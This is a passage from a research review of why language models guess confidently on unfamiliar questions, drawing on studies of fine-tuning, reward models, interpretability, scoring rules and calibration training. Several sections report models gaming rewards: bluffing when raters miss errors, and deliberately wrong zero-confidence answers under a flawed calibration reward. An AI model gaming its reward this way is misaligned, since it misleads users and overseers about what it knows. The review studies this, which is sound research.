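The blind guess is the same for every question. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would give it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B in several ways that differed only in how unfamiliar examples were handled. For MMLU's multiple-choice questions, they trained one version on correct letters spread evenly over A to D, and another on unfamiliar examples labelled B half the time and C the other half. Both versions favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first version's probabilities approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second's approached half B and half C.

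On trivia questions, a version of the model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A second version, trained with "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. A third version was trained on the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned at random, and it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. These labels therefore help only if they are attached to questions the model can't answer.

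In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is whatever earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues compared two rewards that differed only in the score for abstaining:

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstaining | Average for a random guess among four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining scored as an error | +2 | −3 | −3 | −1.75 |
| Abstaining scored as neutral | +2 | −3 | 0 | −1.75 |

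An answer with probability p of being right earns an average reward of 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3. Under the first reward, answering is better than abstaining if there is any chance of being right, while under the second, abstaining is better whenever p is below 60%. Accordingly, on unfamiliar questions, models trained with the first reward guessed and those trained with the second abstained, although both rewards penalised wrong answers equally.

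Raters miss some errors, which changes this calculation. Suppose an unnoticed error gets the same +2 as a correct answer, and raters catch a quarter of wrong answers. A random guess among four options then scores about 1.06 on average, compared with 0 for abstaining. Raters would have to catch more than 53% of wrong answers before abstaining scored higher. A model can therefore learn to bluff even if raters punish every error they see and don't mind an honest "I don't know".

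On the same account, supervised fine-tuning is a strong alternative to preference training as an explanation for confident answers. If a developer fine-tunes a model on full answers to every question, the model should attempt every question even before preference training begins.

### When the reward model guesses

Reward models also tend towards a default score on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to score correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. Half the answers in the familiar training examples were correct. When all the answers in the unfamiliar training examples were correct, scores on unfamiliar test questions drifted towards 1, even for wrong answers. When they were all wrong, scores drifted towards 0, even for correct answers.

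Kang and colleagues argue that a reward model does more harm by scoring answers too high than by scoring them too low. Scoring invented details as facts encourages the chat model to invent more, whereas marking down every detail the reward model can't verify trains the chat model to leave such details out.

To test this, they had Llama 2 7B write biographies and plot summaries after training against one of two reward models. Both were built on Llama 2 7B and learned from an automatic fact checker that gave +2 for each true statement and −3 for each false one. The standard reward model learned from texts by GPT-3.5. These could contain true details that Llama had no means of verifying, which would teach the reward model to give high scores to unfamiliar details. The "conservative" one learned from Llama's own texts, in which details about unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong. On unfamiliar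 subjects, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the reward and the conservative one didn't. These are the average shares of true statements in the resulting texts:

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Then RL with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Then RL with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Training with the conservative reward model led the chat model to give less detail about unfamiliar subjects. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, the model with only supervised fine-tuning described a small yellow dog that lived with a boy named Jimmy. After the conservative reward training, it called the show a series of short films featuring puppets. "Short films" is wrong, but the second answer contains much less invented detail.

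These experiments come closer than those on style to the claim's scenario, in which a reward model scores answers outside its competence. They show that its errors there depend on its training data and needn't favour confident answers. However, an automated fact checker, rather than people, supplied the labels. If raters usually chose the more detailed answer on obscure subjects, a preference reward model might learn to reward detail on any unfamiliar subject, but Kang and colleagues didn't test this. They also trained each model for a single task, and acknowledge their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones.

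### How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines

Kang and colleagues observed behaviour, whereas Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the mechanism inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced part of its network with an approximation built from "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept such as a place or a symptom. They then traced which features activated or suppressed others on a given prompt, and checked the result by changing features in the original model.

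They gave the model an unknown name. When they prompted it as a base model would be prompted, with the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it supplied "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in the chat format, it apologised and said that it couldn't find a definitive record of such a person. The tracing suggests this sequence for the chat version:

1. Features that respond to the chat format itself activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model starts with a push towards declining.
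2. The name activates "unknown name" features, which seem to switch on for names in general and add to that push.
3. The word "sport" activates features that push towards naming a sport. With Batkin, the push towards declining is stronger, and the apology begins.
4. With Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

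Changing the features mostly had the expected effects. Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them on the Jordan prompt sometimes made it give replies such as "Underspecified".

The mechanism misfires when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, one of the researchers behind the study, it answered that it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the same "known" features as Michael Jordan's. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model also declined to name a paper by Karpathy.

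In Haiku, fine-tuning built a tendency to decline, and confident errors occur when recognizing a name removes that tendency. This reverses part of the usual criticism. The study doesn't separate supervised fine-tuning from preference training, so the effect can't be attributed to either one.

This evidence also comes from a handful of prompts in one model. Lindsey and colleagues found their method informative on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the successes as evidence that a mechanism exists, not that it is general. In one test, activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to name Jordan's sport. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests that the circuit is only part of the mechanism.

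### A signal that predates chat training

The Haiku study built on earlier work with open models, where researchers could examine both base and chat versions. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

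They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate directions, to find directions that are active almost only on known entities or almost only on unknown ones. The best directions worked across all four entity types. One direction for unknown entities was active on "Michael Joordan" but not on "Michael Jordan", and one for known entities was active on "12 Angry Men" but not on "20 Angry Men".

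Ferrando and colleagues found these directions in the base model, then used them to change how the chat model responded. Strengthening the "unknown" direction in the two-billion-parameter version raised refusals to nearly 100% on questions about unknown entities and could make the model decline to answer about a famous player. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, while strengthening the "known" direction reduced them only slightly. The nine-billion-parameter model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

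The base model therefore already distinguishes names it has facts about from names it doesn't, and chat training appears to connect that distinction to refusal. Ferrando and colleagues also found that the "unknown" direction works partly by making certain attention heads attend less to the name. These heads, the parts of the network that move information between words, normally carry facts from the name to the place where the answer begins.

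The connection is incomplete, though. When the researchers asked the chat model whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, it still leaned towards "Yes". They also looked at questions that chat models had answered rather than declined. In an earlier Gemma model, they found an internal direction associated with text about undisclosed or uncertain information. Its activity before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. So the model sometimes answered wrongly even when its internal activity gave a usable, if imperfect, sign of the error.

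### What later work confirms

The best-supported finding is that a familiar name can lead a model to answer wrongly when it should decline. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied about 12,000 factual questions with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's output changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error if it depended heavily on the name. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together. Other wrong answers, such as a birthplace invented for an unknown person, hardly depended on the name.

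Associated errors, those connected to the name, looked almost the same inside the model as correct recall. Methods that detect errors from Llama's internal states and probabilities scored between 0.48 and 0.69 AUROC on them, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on unconnected errors. Refusal training had a similar limit, teaching a model to refuse 82% of questions that had led to unconnected errors but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones. Better rewards alone may not fix this, because a model can't easily learn to decline when its internal state looks almost the same as when it is right.

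Associated errors are also more common on subjects people are likely to ask about. They made up 1% of Llama's answers on the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 14% on the most-viewed, while unconnected errors fell from 94% to 34%.

The default towards declining has less support. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten open chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their questions included some with no definite answer and others whose accompanying text lacked the necessary information. They compared the score of the most probable token that would begin an answer with that of the most probable token that would begin an abstention:

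margin = highest score for an answering token − highest score for an abstaining token

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. Each part of the network adds its own contribution to the margin, so the total can be traced back to individual parts. Parts that pushed towards answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while parts that pushed towards abstaining mostly acted later. The later push was often too weak, and the margin was still positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

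The models contained better information about when to answer than they used. A small classifier trained on the contributions of the relevant parts was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the margin at this decision, and it reduced mistaken abstentions from 32% to 13%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these models fail at control rather than knowledge. They studied only finished chat models, so they can't say which stage of training left the push to abstain too weak.

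Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that Qwen3-1.7B seems to answer by default. The model refused 147 of 784 questions, all about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions named a year. It refused none of the obscure questions about earlier events and got about two-thirds of them wrong. It had apparently learned to refuse when a question mentions a recent date, but not when the subject is obscure.

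Training may explain the difference from Haiku. Kazei notes that Meta's training of Llama 3 included a stage that generated refusals for questions the model had answered confidently but wrongly, which closely resembles what Schulman and Kang et al. recommend. Llama 3.2 3B also had the strongest internal signal of correctness among the three model families Kazei compared, though the comparison can't show that this training caused it. Different training could also explain why some models in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) often declined to describe little-known people, while others always wrote a confident biography.

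Steering experiments also leave it uncertain how directly recognition controls refusal. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) perfectly separated invented from real entities using the internal activity of the small Gemma 2 chat model. Yet amplifying a feature that responded to unknown names, by up to 50 times, did not change the model's refusals. Ferrando and colleagues had used a different procedure to raise refusals to nearly 100% in a model of the same family and size, so the choice of feature or method evidently matters a lot. Galeone and colleagues also report that the angle between the directions for detecting fake entities and for refusing is the same before and after instruction tuning. But they calculated both directions from the model's output weights, so this mainly shows that tuning hardly changed those weights.

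Kazei found that pushing Qwen's internal state towards refusal made every reply start like a refusal, but only about a third went on to decline. Forcing the opening words alone had the same effect. Studies that identify refusals by typical phrases, such as the one by Ferrando and colleagues, may therefore count some replies as refusals even though they go on to answer.

### Training on invented researchers

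If the signal exists but chat training uses it poorly, a suitable reward should be able to strengthen its connection to the model's choice to answer or decline. The blogger kalomaze tried this in *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness* with Qwen3-8B, which usually treated made-up researchers as real when asked detailed questions about them.

The experiment used the same kind of pairwise reward model as RLHF, but with constructed pairs instead of human judgements. For invented researchers, the chosen answer was an admission of not recognising the name, and the rejected one contained made-up details. For well-known researchers, the chosen answer was informative, and the rejected one was a false denial of knowing the person. kalomaze produced these denials by starting the model's reply with a note that it didn't know the name, then removed the note before training. Because a denial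 was right for one group and wrong for the other, the reward model could not succeed by always favouring humble language.

kalomaze left the language model itself unchanged and trained only one added layer, which turned its internal state into a score. This was enough to rank every pair correctly:

| Question about | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Real researcher | 2.08 | 0.36 |
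| Invented researcher | 1.88 | 0.50 |

The first attempts at reinforcement learning used unequal numbers of real and invented people and maximized the score, and the model increasingly denied knowing real people. kalomaze then balanced the two groups and rewarded answers for matching the range of scores that chosen answers had received. After about 300 steps, the model had largely stopped inventing details about unseen fake researchers and still answered questions about real ones. In one example of a different kind, it corrected a user's false statement that it had previously accepted, but got another detail wrong.

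This is a small, informal experiment on one model, but it bears directly on the claim. Preference training can reward admissions of ignorance if the preference data do, and here the model already contained the information needed. However, the real researchers were chosen by their Wikipedia traffic, so they were all famous. The model may have learned to express doubt about anyone who isn't famous, and a test with real but obscure researchers would show whether it had.

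### Unknown names and inapplicable methods

Nearly all of this evidence concerns missing facts, and most of it concerns unfamiliar names. A lack of domain fit often looks different. An engineer who asks for the fatigue limit of an aluminium bracket uses only familiar terms, and the model may know a lot about both aluminium and fatigue. But the fatigue limit is a concept suited to steel and may not apply to aluminium. If other models work like Haiku, familiar terms would make them less likely to decline, as Karpathy's name did for Haiku. This is an extrapolation, since Lindsey and colleagues did not test such a question.

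Studies of reasoning suggest that an internal signal of whether a model can answer factual questions may not extend to questions that require a method. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) recorded the internal activity of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters after they had read a question but before they began to answer. A simple classifier trained on trivia questions could predict from this activity whether the answer would be right. It also worked on other kinds of factual question, and its scores were closely related to whether a model would say "I don't know". It did much worse on questions that required mathematical reasoning.

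*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested whether a model's internal states predict its errors better than external classifiers do. They did for factual questions but had no consistent advantage for mathematics, and on one set of word problems the external classifiers were usually better. The difficulty of the mathematics problems seemed to come from their structure, which is visible from outside the model, rather than from anything particular to the model. On factual questions, much of the predictive signal came from the names and nouns alone, which again suggests that the signal reflects familiarity with the subject.

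Models can have internal information about whether their reasoning is correct. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained classifiers on the internal states of reasoning models to distinguish correct from incorrect answers, and they did so more reliably in mathematics than in logic. But the test questions came from the same datasets used for training, and a wrong answer in mathematics usually comes from a mistake in applying a valid method. To find a signal for domain fit, researchers would need pairs of questions that use equally familiar terms but where a standard method is valid for only one, such as a question about a steel shaft and one about an aluminium bracket.

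## What happens when training rewards correct answers

In Kang and colleagues' experiments, models guessed at unfamiliar questions when abstaining earned the same reward as a wrong answer. Most benchmarks and ordinary correctness rewards also score abstentions the same as wrong answers. This suggests that models may answer confidently where they know little because guessing scores higher than abstaining, rather than because of preference training.

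In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chat models what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and no model answered that it didn't know. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), they argue that learning to predict text makes some errors of this kind likely, and that the way models are scored afterwards gives developers little reason to remove them.

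### Facts that appear only once

Base models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because their training text repeats it many times. Most people's birthdays appear rarely or never, and no pattern connects a name to a date.

To work out how many errors this causes, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the simpler task of recognising them. Suppose we mix equal numbers of true statements and plausible false ones, and call a statement true whenever the base model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that

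share of errors in the model's own output ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ

The ratio is tiny for birthdays, since each has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often real text and the model's own text fall above the threshold. Training usually makes δ small, because otherwise the model could predict text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

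The next step uses Alan Turing's estimator, in which the share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, about 20% of future birthday questions should concern people whose birthdays weren't in the text. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that we could choose those people's true birthdays at random after training without changing the model. The model therefore can't separate the true dates from the false ones, and misclassifies half of these statements on average, or about 10% of the total. Doubling that 10% gives an error rate of at least about 20%. With 100 million training examples and a δ of zero, the smaller corrections in the full theorem reduce this to about 18%.

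The result holds even if the training text has no errors and includes many people saying they don't know. On this analysis, adding refusals would not be enough to change models' habit of answering, which Leitão Filho and colleagues blamed on the scarcity of refusals in internet text.

However, the theorem constrains only models with a small δ. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large. Later training can move a model toward that behavior, so the theorem doesn't imply that finished chat models must invent birthdays. Kalai and colleagues need a separate argument to explain why these models still invent them.

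### Why guessing earns higher marks

Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. An answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average, and abstaining scores 0. To maximize its expected score, a model should guess whenever p is above 0.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which language models grade answers to real users' questions out of 10. Even there, saying "I don't know" would probably score 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer that contains hallucinations can score 5 or 6 under the grading instructions.

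Two OpenAI models show how much the scoring matters. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column of this table subtracts a point for each error:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

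More generally, suppose an error costs L points. Answering then earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when

p > L / (1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold rises to 75% for a 3-point penalty and 90% for a 9-point penalty. Kang and colleagues' threshold of 60% follows from the same rule, with a penalty of 1.5 points.

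Teachers have long penalized wrong answers in exams. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when errors are heavily penalized. When they told GPT-5-mini that only right answers counted, it stopped abstaining almost entirely, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

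They also tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple way of reducing hallucinations. A model answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. These are the average scores on SimpleQA without and with this check:

| Model | Ordinary question, accuracy | Stated rule, no penalty | Stated rule, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
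| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

On ordinary questions, the check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but it also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty, every model scored higher with the check. The gains in the middle column are weaker evidence for the check, because abstaining was pointless there and the researchers instead had the model pick the better of its two answers.

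The four models were also overconfident when the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer. Without the check, all of them scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so each would have done better by never answering.

This experiment shows that the scoring rule can change which version of a system looks better, but not how much of current models' guessing is due to leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores, which is very plausible, but they don't measure the effect. Three of the four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, so they probably know how such choices are made, though the paper includes no evidence from inside the company.

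### Rewards for honest confidence

The same arithmetic applies more directly to training. A plain correctness reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of how confident the model claims to be. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer, and subtracted the squared error of that confidence:

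reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a model that claims 100% confidence earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A model that claims 30% confidence earns 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, for an average of 0.09.

| Stated confidence | Average plain reward | Average reward with the confidence term |
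|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 | −0.40 |
| 60% | 0.3 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0.3 | 0.00 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². For a given answer, this is highest when q equals p. The average reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Statisticians call the squared-error term in the reward a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest confidence earns the best average score.

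Damani and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, so preference training played no part. They trained some models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and often removed one or both of the paragraphs that contained the answer. They trained others on maths problems. These are the ECEs, in percent:

| Trained on | Tested on | Base model | Plain correctness reward | With the confidence term |
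|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 53 | 37 | 3 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 40 | 46 | 21 |
| Maths | Maths | 39 | 26 | 10 |
| Maths | Five other datasets | 45 | 49 | 25 |

Training on HotpotQA with the plain reward improved the model's calibration on that dataset and worsened it on the others. Most of this difference comes from accuracy, which rose from 40% to 63% on HotpotQA but stayed at about 53% on the other datasets. Assuming the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence rose from about 93% to nearly 100% on both HotpotQA and the other datasets.

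Critics attribute this pattern to preference training, yet no rater had compared any answers. The effect was modest, though, and the base model was already badly overconfident. The other datasets also included grade-school maths, so not all of them were outside the model's competence.

Adding the confidence term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by only about one point. The change in the reward mattered more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. When the researchers gave that instruction to the model trained with the plain reward, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37% to 34%. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that errors on other datasets remain high, and that their model can still give high confidence to answers that contradict each other.

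In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) took a finished chat model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and trained only its stated confidence, q. The reward was log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. This is another proper scoring rule, and it penalizes false certainty severely, since a wrong answer loses 0.9 points at 60% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

On trivia questions like those used in training, the ECE fell from 35% to 2%. The model also became better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86), while accuracy stayed at 63%. PPO-M and PPO-C, the corrections to preference rewards described earlier, left the ECE at 33% and 36%.

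The improvement carried over to some unfamiliar material. On medical exam questions, the ECE fell from 45% to 11%. On common-sense questions it hardly changed, from 28% to 29%, although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. The finished model evidently had usable information about its reliability that its confidence scores didn't reflect. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested only models with three to nine billion parameters, and they trained a confidence score from 0 to 10, so their results are weak evidence about the tone of ordinary prose.

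### How scoring rules can fail

Scoring rules can also teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. If the reward is only a squared-error penalty on stated confidence, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right loses p(1 − p) on average, or 0.21 points for an answer with a 30% chance of being right. It would lose nothing by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that small models learn this trick. When they rewarded Qwen2.5 3B only for its confidence scores, accuracy fell to nearly zero on every dataset. They then restored the point for a right answer but doubled the weight of the squared error. Under this reward, an honest attempt with probability p of being right earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is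 below 50%. On their version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, accuracy was 10% on hard questions and 53% on easy ones, compared with 21% and 63% under a plain correctness reward.

Some of the deliberately wrong answers were "Unknown", with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues count this as exploiting the reward, because the training questions had answers and the model stopped attempting to find them. A user might still prefer "Unknown" to a guess that is probably wrong.

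Damani and colleagues' reward avoids the problem, since an attempt with an honestly stated confidence earns at least zero on average. Tan and colleagues also show how rewards of this kind relate to abstention thresholds. We can picture a separate exam for every threshold t between 0 and 1, with the matching penalty for errors. A model that states confidence c answers in the exams with thresholds below c and abstains in the rest. If the exam with threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), the total mark is 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is Damani and colleagues' reward. Stating a confidence is therefore like choosing, for every possible penalty, whether to answer or abstain.

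Tan and colleagues ranked eight rewards by how much overconfidence each should produce, from most to least. Each still encouraged the model to do its best on the question. The results broadly followed the predicted order across three models of roughly two to four billion parameters. Models trained with the plain correctness reward were the most overconfident, while those trained with Damani and colleagues' reward gave confidence close to their accuracy. One combination of model and dataset did not fit the pattern, apparently because the model often failed to follow the answer format.

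### Training away refusals and bringing them back

Rewarding correct answers can also make a model less likely to abstain. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition maths problems with a correctness reward. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, but every training problem was answerable, so this reply was never rewarded. After training, all four models declined unanswerable questions less often. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable maths word problems dropped from 30% to 8%.

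The researchers then had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of the training problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary quantity, and rewarded "I don't know" on those. This table compares training without these problems and with a 10% share of them:

| Model | Refusals, unanswerable maths | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (base) | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
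| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B (base) | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

In three of the four models, adding a small share of unanswerable problems to the training questions restored refusals with a modest drop in accuracy, and the refusals extended to factual questions. The smallest model needed a larger share.

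The experiment by Shi and colleagues supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Nobody can answer the factual questions they used, such as where all aliens are located. On answerable training problems, "I don't know" still earned no reward, so a model that couldn't solve one did best by guessing. The tests of answerable questions covered only maths, so a model that had started refusing almost every factual question would have scored just as well.

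Two methods from 2025, both called KnowRL, more directly address what a model doesn't know. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gave +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, plus a smaller reward for reasoning whose factual statements matched an external source. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, answering has an expected score of 3p − 1, compared with 1 for refusing. On these scores alone, the model should answer only when p is greater than two-thirds.

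On 300 SimpleQA questions, training reduced a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model's wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7%. Refusals rose by almost the same amount, and the number of right answers stayed at five. The model therefore guessed less often but didn't become more knowledgeable. It still guessed far more often than the reward should encourage, since it attempted 59% of the questions and got about 3% of those right.

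Ren and colleagues also changed the reward for refusing from +1 to −1, the same as for a wrong answer. Refusals rose at first, presumably because the penalty for errors made the model cautious. Later in training the model went back to guessing, and its wrong answers reached 78.7%. This matches Kang and colleagues' result.

In the same study, a version trained with DPO gave wrong answers to 88% of the questions. The preferred answers came from DeepSeek R1, a much larger model, rather than from human choices, so this result may not be evidence against preference training in general. It fits Schulman's warning about training small models on a larger model's answers.

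The other method, *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025), uses no outside information about what is true. The model invents tasks it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges the feasibility of each task eight times. The reward is the share of those judgements that agree with the majority. Over 30 rounds, the researchers' measure of how consistently a model recognised its limits rose from 34% to 43% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 39% to 48% for Qwen2.5 7B. On an outside set of answerable and unanswerable questions, a combined measure of precision and recall rose by six to seven points for both models.

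This method rewards consistency, and a model could consistently overestimate what it can do. Kale and Dhami also had to filter out tasks that were too easy or too strange, because the models had begun to reach agreement by producing them. The gain on outside questions is encouraging but modest.

Published gains in this area call for some caution. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods for making models more factual, including KnowRL, by Ren and colleagues. They could not fully reproduce any method's published results, and no method reliably beat the untrained model on a common benchmark. The released KnowRL model abstained on most SimpleQA questions, and its score rose from 2.0 to 5.7 largely because the metric leaves out refusals. Some of Amatya and colleagues' own training runs ended with a model that refused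 almost everything, so rewarding abstention can also make a model refuse too often.

### What is left for preference training to explain

Overconfidence doesn't require preference data. Damani and colleagues' base model was overconfident before any reward training, and rewarding it only for correct answers made it more overconfident outside the training field. So when a finished chat model is overconfident on unfamiliar questions, raters' preferences aren't necessarily the cause.

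However, grading for correctness explains guessing better than it explains a confident tone. A correctness reward gives the same score to "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X", if the checker accepts both. It encourages a model to answer but doesn't discourage hedging. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised hedging, even when the answer was wrong. Preference training can therefore make a model sound confident about guesses it might have made anyway.

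Grading and taste are also less distinct than the two explanations suggest. WildBench's grading instructions rank a flawed answer above an unhelpful admission of ignorance, much as a human rater might. Kalai and colleagues themselves list RLHF among the methods that reduce hallucination. They cite OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, but in that paper supervised fine-tuning alone reduced it more.

Many models, including Tülu 3 and DeepSeek R1, are trained with rewards for both correct answers and preferred ones. Either reward may have started their overconfidence, and the other may then have strengthened it. To measure each reward's effect, researchers would have to train four copies of one base model, with neither reward, each reward alone and both together, then compare how often each copy guesses and how sure it sounds in familiar and unfamiliar fields. The studies described here each tested only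 part of this design, so they show that either reward can cause overconfidence but not how much each contributes to it in the models people use.

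## How chat models behave on questions beyond their competence

Finished chat models differ greatly in how often they guess. On one benchmark of difficult facts, some models give a wrong answer to more than half of the questions they don't get right, while others decline to answer nearly all of theirs. Their developers presumably all use some form of preference training, so that stage alone doesn't determine how a model behaves when it doesn't know an answer. It is harder to tell whether preference training makes overconfidence worse outside a model's competence, because any model that sounds equally confident on every question looks more overconfident as questions get harder.

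### Measuring guesses about difficult facts

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton. The right answer is 24.8, an answer of 25 counts as partly right, and a model that doesn't know should admit it. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and publishes results for new ones as they appear.

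OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers tried them on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough. Models must answer from memory, without a search tool. The instructions ask for just the answer, or a clear statement that the model doesn't know, and add that "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A grading model then sorts the replies into right, partly right, wrong and not attempted, which gives three measures:

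accuracy = right ÷ all questions

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. A model that attempted every question would have a rate close to 100%, however much it knew.

The net score subtracts a point for each error. By the penalty rule given earlier, a model maximises its score by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Unlike an open rubric, the instructions don't state the penalty. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original results.

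These instructions encourage abstention more than most users do, so models may guess more often in ordinary use. They also leave little room for hedging. The grading model counts a reply that admits ignorance as not attempted, even if the reply then names the right answer as one of two possibilities. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model answers or declines, and provides almost no information about its tone.

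### How guessing has changed since 2025

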